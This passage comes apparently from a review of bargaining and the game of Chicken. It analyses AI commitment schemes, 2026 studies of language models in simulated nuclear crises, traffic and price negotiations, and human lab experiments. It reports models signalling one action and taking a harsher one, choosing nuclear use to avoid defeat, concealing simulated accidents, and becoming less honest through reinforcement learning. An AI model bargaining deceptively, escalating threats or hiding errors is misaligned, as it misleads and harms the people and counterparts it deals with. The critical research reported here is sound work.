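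DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate. They also gave a partial answer to the selection problem, where players may disagree about which improvement to adopt. Each player can safely accept enough outcomes to guarantee both players at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome, one where neither can do better without the other doing worse. With Hutter's payoffs of 40, 30, 0 and −30, that is 0 each, so a failed standoff leaves a player no worse off than yielding would have.

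This protection could also encourage recklessness. If a collision leaves Anna no worse off than yielding to a firm opponent, she loses nothing by always standing firm, and neither does Ben. If both do so and then renegotiate to the guaranteed minimum, they get 0 each, far below the 22.5 they would average at the mixed equilibrium without the protection.

The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers conditions on what players demand. Under one condition, a player must make the same demands it would have made if the other player had refused to take part. Under a stricter condition, its demands must match those it would have made if it had known about the refusal in advance. The countries' commissions address the problem differently, by still acting as though a clash were a war. But the countries themselves might appoint more aggressive commissions once they know that no war will follow.

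The proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues also assumes that players are certain others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. One reason to expect this is that a player who bargains harder against renegotiators may lose the chance of a better outcome. But the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an agent might use a crude signal, such as whether its opponent renegotiates at all, and demand more from opponents that do. It also warns that one of the paper's algorithms offers its fallback too freely and needs reworking to prevent exploitation.

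### Can the other side verify the commitment?

DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that they study an idealised setting, in which programs can read each other's source code exactly. A company that uses a commercial language model usually can't show a rival the model's weights, and the rival couldn't tell from the weights alone how the model responds to threats. The three-step method might be easier to check, since its prompts and surrounding code are readable, but the rival would still need evidence that the company is running them.

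Baumann hoped that threateners might one day run faithful simulations of the agents they threaten. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) takes a less demanding approach, using commitments that others can verify afterwards, so that a company that broke one could face a penalty.

Center on Long-Term Risk argues that an agent may need to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets its demands still has something to lose from a refused threat. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then leave nobody to approve the change. Developers probably can't yet leave such planning to the models. The group's researchers report that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background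 material, though this is an informal impression and not a test result.

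## Language models in longer standoffs

Each threat in the previous section called for a single response. In a longer standoff, a model can make a threat, see how its opponent responds, and then carry the threat out or drop it, while the opponent learns from what the model does. Three studies from 2026 put language models in such standoffs, one in a nuclear crisis, one in traffic and one in a market.

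### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and an actual action, which could differ. It had 30 options. Eight were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The rest escalated from diplomatic protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Each option had a number, but the model was given only verbal descriptions. Surrender was −95, announcing that nuclear weapons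 were under consideration was 125, the first actual use of one was 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000.

Both sides moved at the same time. Neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over, so a signal could influence only later turns.

The side with the higher-numbered action gained territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Otherwise, the side ahead on the last turn won. Threats against cities earned less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon.

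### Was losing worse than war?

These rules don't produce the payoffs of Chicken. Suppose each side can choose only a low or a high action, and the gap between them is worth 1 point. If both choose the same level, no territory changes hands and each gets 0, so R and P are both 0. If only one escalates, it gets 1 (T) and the other gets −1 (S). S is below P, whereas in Chicken it is above P, so escalating is the better choice whatever the opponent does.

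Payne compares the structure to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. That is closer, but in a prisoner's dilemma both players do better if they both hold back than if they both escalate, while here those two outcomes score the same. Nuclear combat destroyed both sides' forces, but only territory counted towards victory. A game would also have ended if both sides had chosen all-out nuclear war in the same turn. Every game had a winner, so that ending never occurred, and Payne gives no score for it.

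The models didn't see the numbers, so they could still have treated nuclear war as worse than defeat, but some of the stories gave them reasons not to. In one, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders, and the prompt included the statement that "all options must be considered". In another, the side that hesitated faced annihilation.

The models' choices are mixed evidence on whether they would rather lose than go to all-out war. In roughly 650 choices, only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. Claude threatened the opponent's cities but never chose to destroy them. But the models were willing to risk war to avoid losing. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was "extremely dangerous" but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It then used a nuclear weapon and won. A player in Chicken may also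 accept a small risk of a collision, so this doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would prefer defeat to certain disaster, and no model ever faced that choice.

### Threats and concessions

Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats, in which one side announced what it would do if the other took some step. The opponent chose a less aggressive action on the next turn after 77 of them (27%), and stayed at the same level or escalated after the other 208 (73%). Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but this count doesn't separate opponents who escalated from those who stayed at the same level.

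Nuclear actions had a similar record. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 such actions, which included mere signalling. After actual nuclear use, they de-escalated even less often, 18% of the time by one count in the paper and 14% (four cases out of 28) by another. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account for general readers, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) both give 25% as the figure for actual nuclear use.

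These rates are hard to interpret because Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. The threats helped if that baseline was 15% of turns, but backfired if it was 40%.

The scoring may explain much of the threats' failure. Unlike in Chicken, the best reply to an opponent who will escalate is to escalate too, because matching protects territory and backing down loses it. So even a model that fully believed a threat had no reason to back down. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often didn't carry them out. Claude made 34 and was more likely to follow through, but its threats led to de-escalation only slightly more often (29% against 27%).

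No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Models de-escalated only by using less force, and the mildest action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of choices. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and suggests that training may have made surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models may have avoided concessions to protect their reputations. A simpler explanation is that a concession gave away territory and the rules offered nothing in return.

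### Words and deeds

The three models differed in how well their actions matched their signals, and in how they did with and without a deadline:

| | Action matched signal | Used nuclear weapons | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% of turns | 86% of games | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

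When the models' actions differed from their signals, GPT-5.2 usually did less than it had announced, Claude usually did more, and Gemini was about equally likely to do either.

Payne describes Claude's strategy as building trust and then exploiting it. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but its actions between 200 and 500 exceeded its signals 70% of the time.

Part of this pattern probably comes from the measurement. An action matches a signal if their numbers are less than 50 apart. At the bottom of the scale, a model could announce military exercises (40), launch a full-scale assault (80) and still count as honest. Near the top, most neighbouring options are at least 100 apart, so a difference of one step usually counts as a mismatch. Sorting turns by the action taken also makes high actions look deceptive, because an unusually high action is likely to exceed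 the signal that came before it. But some of the deception was real. On turn 40 of one game, Claude signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) but instead threatened to destroy the opponent's cities (850).

One of Payne's main examples of deception is mistaken. In a game against Gemini, after many turns of restraint, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, but a random accident built into the simulation raised its action to 1,000, which is all-out war.

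### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew. GPT-5.2 changed the most between the two settings. Without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the time. Claude beat it in all three of their games without a deadline and lost to it in all three games that had one.

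GPT-5.2's early restraint may have helped it later. Near the end of one game, Claude had almost 4 of the 5 points it needed and thought GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because it had not carried out its nuclear threats. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

A last turn also changes the incentives, because the opponent can't retaliate against an escalation made on it. Claude jumped from 175 to 850 on the last possible turn of a game without a deadline, which suggests that GPT-5.2 wasn't the only model to respond to this change.

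Payne acknowledges, however, that the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power, while two of the four deadline stories involved a threat to the regime or the nation's survival. The contest over minerals is better evidence that the deadline itself mattered, because its stakes were economic and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both games it played in that scenario. Separating the effect of the deadline from that of the story would require running the same stories with and without deadlines.

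Games between copies of the same model also differed. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude finished in seven. One Claude copy was close to defeat when it threatened the other's cities, and it won because the other had chosen a weaker threat. Each model played itself only once, so it is unclear how often these outcomes would occur.

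### Objections to the design

The accidents drew the sharpest criticism. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, including signalling, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an option one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Prompts invited the models to consider disclosing their accidents, but none ever did.

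*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the accidents always escalated the conflict and that Payne counted the results as the models' own behaviour. Two of the three all-out wars began when an accident replaced a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. Both games ended immediately, so nobody could explain or apologise. Payne's paper reports that GPT-5.2 chose neither war, but elsewhere describes the model as willing to start one.

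The post also suggests that Claude avoided all-out war partly by luck, and a rough calculation supports this. Claude reached the level of threatening cities ten times, and an accidental escalation of two or three steps from there means all-out war. If Claude chose that level deliberately each time, with a 10% chance of an accident, and accidents of one, two and three steps were equally likely, it had only about an even chance of avoiding all-out war all ten times.

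The headlines also need careful reading. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. In Payne's paper, both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of games. But a game could last 40 turns, and according to the LessWrong post, no model used nuclear weapons in more than 11% of its actions.

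Another objection is that the prompts steered the models towards Cold War behaviour. Payne has three replies: a familiar setting lets models draw on their training, each model played both countries, and the models behaved very differently given the same prompts. The last reply is good evidence that the prompts didn't determine everything, but they may still have made all three models more aggressive. Testing that would require a comparison with milder prompts. Some of the models' apparent personality also came from the prompts. Gemini often wrote about using its reputation for unpredictability, but the prompt for one of the two leaders described that leader as unpredictable, and Claude wrote similar things in the same role. GPT-5.2 never did, so the models still differed in how they used the description.

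Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games like this provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because classic writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat when the alternative is nuclear war. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it doesn't account for GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline.

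Payne agrees that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that nobody proposes to let these models make nuclear decisions. Payne defends the research because the same habits could matter when models advise people who make serious decisions.

### Driving agents that bargain over road space

In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), one copy of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, represented all the autonomous vehicles on a road, and another represented all the human-driven ones. They bargained over what share of the road space each group would get. Neither copy drove anything, so a failure to agree could not cause a collision as it could in real traffic.

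The agents took turns for up to five rounds. On each turn, an agent wrote a private note with the share it was aiming for, then a public message with the share it claimed. If the two public claims added up to 100% or less at the end of a round, each side got what it had claimed. Every extra round cut the value of the result by 10%. If the fifth round ended without agreement, each side got a share in proportion to its number of vehicles, whatever it had claimed.

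This fallback makes a breakdown much milder than a collision. It still divides the whole road, and the only loss is from delay. A result after five rounds is worth about 66% of the same result after one. If the two groups are equally large, an agent that refuses to the end gets half the road at 66% of its value, or 0.33. If its opponent demands 60% in the first round, giving way is worth 0.40, so yielding is better than a breakdown, as in Chicken. If the opponent demands 70%, giving way is worth only 0.30, and holding out is better.

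By the fifth round, agreeing no longer saves anything, so an agreement that gives one side more than its fallback share must give the other less. In one deadlock, 78% of the vehicles were autonomous. Their agent lowered its claim from 85% to 65% over the five rounds, while the other agent raised its claim from 30% to 50%. The other agent could have had 35% by giving way in the last round, but it held firm and got 22%. The first agent got 78%, more than its final claim.

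Zhou and colleagues ran 1,080 negotiations, of which 750 (69%) ended in agreement. The agents' instructions made the biggest difference. Two agents told to be fair agreed at least 99% of the time, while two told to bargain aggressively for as much road as possible agreed about 30% of the time. Mixed pairs fell in between. Agreement was also less common when the two groups were equally large (58%) than when one was larger (about 70%), perhaps because neither side could easily justify a bigger share. The paper doesn't report how much road the aggressive agents won from the fair ones, so it's unclear whether being aggressive helped them.

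### What came before a breakdown

Zhou and colleagues had the same model assign each private note and public message in the conversations one of six labels: acknowledging the other side's point, giving evidence, ignoring the other side, dismissing its position, pushing it to change, or threatening it.

Under the strict rules for private notes, a plan to raise a bid, hold firm or show resolve didn't count as pushing or threatening. A note counted as pushing only if the agent wrote that it wanted the other side to change, and as a threat only if it described something the agent would do to make the other side worse off if that side refused. Only 16 of 4,958 private notes counted as threats, while the published percentages imply at least 160 threats in public messages. Many of the public threats may therefore have had no plan behind them. The labelling instructions' example of a threat is a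 warning that the agent will raise its own claim, but raising it couldn't lower the other side's fallback share.

Zhou and colleagues use the term "conflict escalation" for exchanges in which one agent pushes or dismisses the other and the other responds by raising its claim. This happened in all 330 breakdowns and in only 20 of the 750 agreements (2.7%).

Most of that difference comes from the length of the talks, a problem that Zhou and colleagues mention but don't measure. The breakdowns took ten turns each, for a total of 3,300. That leaves 1,658 turns for the 750 agreements, so at most 79 agreements can have lasted beyond the first round. An agent can't raise its claim until its second turn, so at least 671 agreements ended before either agent could escalate. At least a quarter of the longer agreements included escalation.

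Hostile words were about as common in talks that failed as in talks that succeeded. After one agent pushed, the other pushed back about 42% of the time in both groups. But it lowered its claim 52% of the time in talks that succeeded and only 24% of the time in talks that failed. Some difference was inevitable, because an agreement requires compatible claims. Still, agents could argue fiercely while giving way, so someone who judged these talks by their tone could easily have misread them.

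### Training a model to bargain over price

Neither of these studies trained its models, so neither shows whether learning makes a model firmer. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested this with a buyer and a seller bargaining over a price. Their game differs from Chicken because both sides get zero if talks fail, which is no worse than conceding the entire gain from the trade.

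In one example, a buyer can get a bag of rice elsewhere for $2 and a seller can sell it elsewhere for $1. Any price in between benefits both and divides a $1 gain between them. In each round, both sides send a message and name a price. If the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. The experiments varied whether each side knew the other's limit.

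Five untrained models reached a deal at least 97% of the time. The side that knew less did better. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer got more than half of the gain with all five models, and about 70% of it when Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the informed side moved towards the other side's ambitious opening offers. Not knowing the seller's limit seems to have worked a little like a commitment, because the buyer had less reason to adjust to that limit.

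They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. The reward was the agent's own share of the gain, or zero if there was no deal. A language model that knew both limits rated each agent's honesty from 0 to 4.

In the rice example, trained buyers lowered the price by about 45 cents, and their honesty rating fell by about 0.35. Sellers trained with GRPO raised the price by 35 cents, and their honesty rating fell by 0.44. Sellers trained with CISPO raised it by 47 cents, and their rating fell by 0.72. After CISPO training, the average price was slightly more than $2, so untrained buyers would have done better to walk away.

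The firmer sellers also lost more deals. The share of talks that ended in a deal fell by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. So although CISPO sellers got higher prices, they gained less from training overall, at 18 cents per negotiation compared with 31 cents for GRPO sellers. Being firmer helped sellers only up to a point, even though a failed deal carried no penalty beyond the missed trade.

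In another experiment, one set of weights learned to play both buyer and seller against itself, but it didn't learn to split the gain evenly. Against an untrained opponent, it pushed the price down as a buyer and up as a seller, but its effect as a seller was two to three times larger. When it played both sides, prices mostly rose and fewer deals went through. When only the buyer knew both limits and both sides used the CISPO-trained model, the seller gained 15 cents, the buyer lost 22 cents, and the total gain from trade fell from 90% to 83% of the available gain. The largest loss in total gain, 14 percentage points, came when the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer.

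When two naive learners play Chicken, one ends up holding firm and the other yielding, so they stop colliding. Here the model instead learned to bargain harder in both roles, and more negotiations broke down.

Training changed the models' offers more than their language. In a negotiation over salt, the trained seller wrote that it wanted a fair price for both parties but asked for $7.00, when the buyer's limit was $6.17. They settled at $6.50. As with the driving agents, the wording of a message poorly predicted how firm the sender would be.

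Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only one small model, without step-by-step reasoning or memory of earlier negotiations. An agent with a reputation to protect might have learned to be more honest or more stubborn.

### Firmness when failure is cheap

Firmness helped agents in these studies when the other side responded by giving way, but it worked less well against an opponent that was also firm. Claude beat GPT-5.2 when GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost when a deadline made GPT-5.2 escalate. Trained sellers got more from untrained buyers, while pairs of aggressive driving agents usually failed to agree.

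In Chicken, a breakdown is the worst result for both sides, but that was not clearly true in any of these three settings. In Payne's game, matching an escalation protected territory. The driving agents had a fallback that still divided the whole road, and a failed sale meant only a missed gain. All three settings therefore probably make firmness look safer than it would be in Chicken.

The stakes matter because the same models can behave very differently in other games. In the study by Cobben and colleagues, copies of GPT-5.2 yielded to each other in at least 95% of the Chicken stories, and so did copies of Gemini 3 Flash. Those stories made a collision the worst outcome for both sides and asked for a single decision. Payne's game differed in both respects and also had a Cold War setting, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered. Payne's code is public, so researchers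 could rerun the same crises with an added rule, stated in the prompt, that all-out war leaves both sides worse off than surrender.

Even then, the disaster would exist only as words in a prompt, and a model that loses a simulated war goes on to the next game unchanged. In the price study, by contrast, each failed deal earned zero reward, and training adjusted the model's weights accordingly. The sellers still became firm enough to lose deals. None of these studies tested whether a large negative reward for a collision would have taught the sellers to yield.

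## People against people in the laboratory

In laboratory experiments on Chicken, people usually choose between two actions on a computer and earn money based on both players' choices. Unlike a language model in a simulated war, they have real money at stake, though the sums are small.

### How often people stand firm

In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010), 192 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, played 40 rounds each. Each player got 7 points if both yielded and 0 if both stood firm. If only one yielded, that player got 3 and the other got 9. Standing firm gained 2 points against a yielder and lost 3 against a firm opponent, so the break-even probability of the opponent standing firm was 2/5. The instructions called the actions X and Y. Opponents were anonymous and changed from round to round, so no one could benefit from a reputation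 for firmness.

In the half of the rounds where players had no outside help, they stood firm 41% of the time and collided 15.9% of the time. The mixed equilibrium predicts 40% and 16%.

Individual sessions fitted the theory less well. Each of the 16 sessions had 12 players of two types, like northbound and southbound drivers. In seven sessions, play stayed close to the mixed equilibrium after the first few rounds. In the other nine, one type stood firm more often than the other, and in three of those the gap grew over time. This doesn't show in the overall average because the firmer type differed between sessions. Two populations of simple learners would also diverge in this way, and they would need more than 20 rounds to diverge fully.

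The experiment used only one set of payoffs, so it can't show whether people become more cautious as a collision gets worse. In theory, they should stand firm less than 6% of the time if each player loses 30 points in a collision. That would be hard to test with real money. Duffy and Feltovich paid a dollar per point for two randomly chosen rounds, plus $5 for turning up, so one such collision in a paid round would have left a player owing money.

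### Advice from a mediator

In the other 20 rounds, a computer acted as a mediator, giving each player a private recommendation drawn with probabilities that everyone knew. The instructions made clear that players could ignore the advice. Each player saw one of four schemes:

- **Coin toss:** the computer always told one player to yield and the other to stand firm.
- **Three-way draw:** it chose with equal probability between mutual yielding and the two one-sided outcomes.
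- **Some collisions:** it told both players to stand firm 20% of the time, and otherwise told one of them to yield.
- **Mostly yielding:** it told both players to yield 80% of the time, and otherwise told one of them to stand firm.

The first three schemes are correlated equilibria, so a player does best by obeying if everyone else obeys. The fourth is not.

| Scheme | Advice followed | Collisions | Average payoff | Payoff if everyone obeyed |
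|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 16% | 5.39 | – |
| Coin toss | 67% | 11% | 5.65 | 6.00 |
| Three-way draw | 73% | 14% | 5.44 | 6.33 |
| Some collisions | 54% | 19% | 5.18 | 4.80 |
| Mostly yielding | 60% | 17% | 5.35 | 6.80 |

Even the coin toss, which would have prevented every collision if everyone had obeyed it, reduced collisions by less than a third. Average payoffs showed no statistically significant difference between the four schemes.

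With a little practice, players learned to disregard many of the recommendations to yield under the "mostly yielding" scheme. The scheme recommended mutual yielding so often that a player told to yield would have averaged 8 points by standing firm against an obedient opponent, compared with about 6.6 by obeying. Players followed about three-quarters of the recommendations to yield in the first few rounds but only slightly more than half by the end. The mediator that Cobben and colleagues gave to language models also advised both sides to yield nearly every time.

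The "some collisions" scheme failed for a different reason. In theory, a player should obey an instruction to stand firm, despite the risk of a collision, because the opponent has probably been told to yield and will obey. At the rates of obedience in the experiment, a player advised to stand firm faced a firm opponent about 40% of the time. That is the break-even probability, so standing firm and yielding had about the same expected payoff. Duffy and Feltovich found no significant link between following the advice to stand firm and earning more. Advice to yield was still worth following.

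With the coin toss, a player whose advice was to stand firm knew for certain that the opponent's advice was to yield. 43% of these players yielded anyway. Given how often opponents followed their own advice, yielding earned these players nearly a point less on average than standing firm would have. They may have doubted that the opponent would obey, or felt uncomfortable taking 9 points and leaving someone else with 3.

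Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, separated these explanations in a similar game. Their payoffs were 48 for standing firm against a yielder, 39 each for mutual yielding, 9 for yielding to a firm player and 3 each for a collision. People followed roughly 80% of the recommendations but were reluctant to follow some. They were more willing to follow recommendations when they played against a computer program that always followed its own. This held even when another participant received the program's earnings, so concern for another person's payoff can't explain the earlier reluctance. Cason and Sharma concluded that players had been unsure what their human opponents would do.

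Such doubts were especially damaging because, under this scheme, players gained nothing by following advice to yield, even if everyone else obeyed. The same was true of the scheme for Anna and Ben with 60% mutual yielding. If opponents ignored each kind of advice equally often, standing firm became the better choice.

### Threats on a one-lane road

Much older experiments gave people a way to threaten each other. In 1960, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss asked pairs of women to imagine that they each owned a trucking company, Acme or Bolt. *Resource Dilemma Games* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) describes the rules. Each player started with $4 and earned 60 cents whenever her truck reached its destination, minus a cent for every second of the trip. The short route included a one-lane stretch, which the trucks approached from opposite ends. If they met there, one eventually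 had to back up. A long route was always open, but each trip on it lost the player 10 cents, so it must have taken 70 seconds.

This is close to Chicken, with a standoff in place of the collision. If the short route takes 20 seconds when clear, and backing up to let the other truck pass adds 15, the player who goes first earns 40 cents and the one who backs up earns 25. If they face each other for a minute before one gives way, even the player who goes first loses 20 cents. Unlike a car crash, a standoff costs little at first, and either player can end it at any moment.

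In some pairs, only Acme had a gate, which she could close to keep Bolt off the main road and then reopen for her own truck. In others, both players had one. Pairs without gates soon learned to share the road, and on average each player made a profit. When only Acme had a gate, both players earned less than players without gates did, although Acme lost less than Bolt. Pairs with two gates did worst and had long standoffs on the main road. *The Face of Bargaining* reports the same ranking of the three conditions and adds that players maximised their payoffs only when neither could make threats.

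The result for pairs with two gates fits the theory, since two players who can both commit may end up worse off than two who can't. Acme's losses are more surprising, because the only player who can commit should gain from that ability.

The explanation may be that a gate is a poor commitment. Acme could reopen it whenever she liked, so closing it showed that she was willing to cause trouble but not that she was unable to give way. Bolt could also block the road with her truck. The gate made it easier to hurt the other player but did not settle who would go first. The experiment is therefore better evidence about giving people an easy way to harm each other than about binding commitments.

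Open Textbooks for Hong Kong suggests that a person who faces a threat may do better not to respond with another threat. This goes further than the results, because the experimenters varied who owned a gate, not how a player responded when the other player closed one. The same account says that many players found ways to deal with the gates and earned more as the game went on, an improvement that the average losses don't show.

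### Playing to win

A more basic objection is that the players may have cared more about beating each other than about the money. In a doctoral thesis on a version of the trucking game, Mack (1969) describes earlier work by Hoffman, Festinger and Lawrence, who found that bargainers want to equal or surpass others.

Such a motive changes the game. Suppose that Anna and Ben, with the standard payoffs, care only about the difference between their scores:

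| | Ben yields | Ben stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna yields** | 0, 0 | −40, 40 |
| **Anna stands firm** | 40, −40 | 0, 0 |

For players who care only about winning, standing firm is the better choice whatever the other player does, as it is under the scoring in Payne's nuclear crisis game. Two such players will crash in every round of what the experimenter calls Chicken, and it is easier to care only about winning when a crash costs a few cents. Most of Duffy and Feltovich's students can't have been playing only to win, since they yielded more often than they stood firm. We can't tell whether the same was true of the women in the trucking game without knowing what each was trying to achieve.

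In Mack's own experiment, 192 students at the University of Stirling played 30 trials in 96 pairs. Pairs of men and pairs of women played alike. Half of the pairs had full information about each other's payoffs and half had only partial information, but this made no detectable difference. This result counts slightly against the theory of commitment, in which a player judges a threat partly by how much the other side would lose by carrying it out.

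He did find links between play and six personality traits, including emotional stability and cooperativeness. But he compared 53 traits with at least four aspects of play. If he used the conventional 5% threshold for significance, about ten links would have appeared by chance, so these six are weak evidence that some kinds of people are firmer than others.

### Talking and losing face

In 1962, Deutsch and Krauss gave the players headphones to test whether the truckers would do better if they could talk. PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) reports that this made no significant difference to what either company earned, and that pairs who talked more did not earn more.

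Requiring people to talk worked slightly better. In *The Face of Bargaining*, it improved results when only one player could make threats, but not when both or neither could. The paper relates these findings to the balance between cooperative and competitive motives, and to the players' need to save face.

Mack quotes Deutsch's reasoning that when two bargainers fail to reach an obvious agreement that would leave both better off, at least one of them probably feels that giving way would be a humiliating loss of face. In the terms of commitment theory, pride adds a penalty for yielding, much like the bet in Schelling's example of the house buyer. Unlike the bet, which is a deliberate tactic, pride can commit someone who never meant to be committed.

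The more a player loses in a collision, the more pride it takes to refuse to yield. On the standard table, yielding to a firm opponent would have to feel as bad as losing 30 points before Ben preferred to crash. In the trucking game, waiting costs a cent a second, so a player who would pay ten cents to avoid backing down can hold out for ten seconds. The other player may then hold out for another ten, so the pair can lose the profit from a trip even if neither is especially stubborn. People may therefore collide more often in the trucking game than they would if a single collision were a disaster.

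### Taking turns

The players without gates reached a good arrangement without a mediator, but they had the same partner on every trip. Duffy and Feltovich's players kept changing partners, so no pair could establish a pattern. The researchers acknowledge that people in fixed pairs might have learned to coordinate on their own.

*How individuals learn to take turns* studied fixed pairs in a game about choosing routes. If both drivers took the first route, each got 0 points. If only one did, that driver got 300 points and the other lost 100. If both took the second route, each lost 200. Two drivers who alternated would each average 100 points a round. The paper reports that 17 of the 24 pairs reached lasting cooperation over about 300 rounds.

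The route game differs from Chicken because the first route is the better choice whatever the other driver does. Alternating should be easier to sustain in Chicken, where yielding is the better response to a firm driver, than in the route game, where yielding loses a driver 100 points each time. In both games, starting to alternate is difficult because one player has to lose first and trust the other to reciprocate. Even pairs who later alternate smoothly often fail at the beginning.

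People can carry the habit of taking turns from one partner to the next. Cason, Lau and Mui (2012) studied another repeated game, in which players share a common resource and never meet the same partner again after a game ends. Players who had taken turns successfully in one game taught later partners to do the same. A few experienced people might therefore be enough to spread the convention through a population, if the partners they met were willing to learn it.

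*The role of dominance in sibling relationships* had siblings play Chicken with each other and compared groups with different levels of dominance. The high-dominance group crashed most often, earned the least, and took turns less than the low-dominance group. The groups did not differ in how often both players yielded, but the high-dominance group had fewer rounds in which exactly one player did. These siblings seem to have had trouble settling whose turn it was.

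### Refusing a committed demand

None of these experiments shows directly what people do when an opponent can't back down. The ultimatum game comes closer. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can only accept or refuse. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The offer is a visible demand that the proposer can't revise. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but people often refuse small offers.

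The responder's refusal looks like a collision in Chicken, but the two games differ in what it costs. Suppose that Ben dislikes being behind, and that trailing by a point feels as bad to him as losing some fraction of a point. The table shows how large that fraction must be before he prefers to refuse:

| Situation | If Ben gives way | If Ben refuses | Fraction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of 2 out of 10 | He gets 2 and trails by 6 | Both get 0 | 0.33 |
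| Duffy and Feltovich's Chicken | He gets 3 and trails by 6 | Both get 0 | 0.5 |
| Standard Chicken | He gets 0 and trails by 40 | Both get −30 | 0.75 |
| Standard Chicken with a crash at −300 | He gets 0 and trails by 40 | Both get −300 | 7.5 |

Somebody who turns down a fifth of the money in an ultimatum game might therefore still swerve for a driver with no steering wheel. If the crash is bad enough, a dislike of unfairness won't make Ben refuse to swerve. Anger might, since an angry person may stop considering the consequences at all, and the calculation doesn't account for that.

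A threatener's own sense of fairness can also weaken a threat. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes has an additional reason not to carry out a threat that would leave them much worse off than its target. The same dislike makes it easier to keep a promise to share fairly. In symmetric Chicken it favours standing firm, because a crash leaves both drivers equally badly off, while yielding to a driver who goes straight leaves the one who yields worse off.

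Belief is the theoretical condition that these experiments support best. People changed what they did when they were confident about what the other side would do, as they were with Cason and Sharma's programs, and hesitated when they were not. The trucking game also gives some support to the condition that only one side should be able to commit, since two gates were worse than one. It's much less safe to assume that people will respond to incentives the way Ben does in the theory. They also care about fairness, losing face and who wins, so they can still reject a demand that leaves them with a small gain. A player who wants to win by firmness would do well to leave the other side more than the least it should rationally accept.

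### Small stakes and student players

The stakes in these experiments were tiny compared with those in a strike or a military crisis. Duffy and Feltovich's players earned about $15 on average for up to an hour. In the route game, 100 points were worth one euro cent, so winning a round earned three cents, and a pair who alternated perfectly for 300 rounds made three euros each. Higher stakes could make players either more cautious or bolder, because they make a collision more frightening and winning more tempting. Multiplying every payoff by the same amount leaves the break-even probability unchanged.

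It's less clear that students are the problem. Mack cites an experiment by Siegel and Harnett (1964), who found that students and business people bargained in much the same way. He also cites Bartos's objection that it isn't useful to generalise from simple experiments to professional negotiators if the experiments leave out the professional role. A union official has to answer to members and has a reputation that outlasts the talks. Recruiting an experienced official to play an anonymous game for points would not recreate those conditions.

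The difference between individuals and groups may matter more. *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken* compared repeated Chicken between two people, among four people and between two teams of two. Before every round, players could signal whether they intended to cooperate. The teams cooperated considerably less than the pairs or the groups of four. Since the team game and the four-person game were equally hard to coordinate, the researchers attributed most of the difference to the team structure of the conflict rather than the number of players. Companies and governments also face each other as groups, so experiments on pairs of individuals may underestimate how often such organizations would collide.

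## People against machines, and how the two compare

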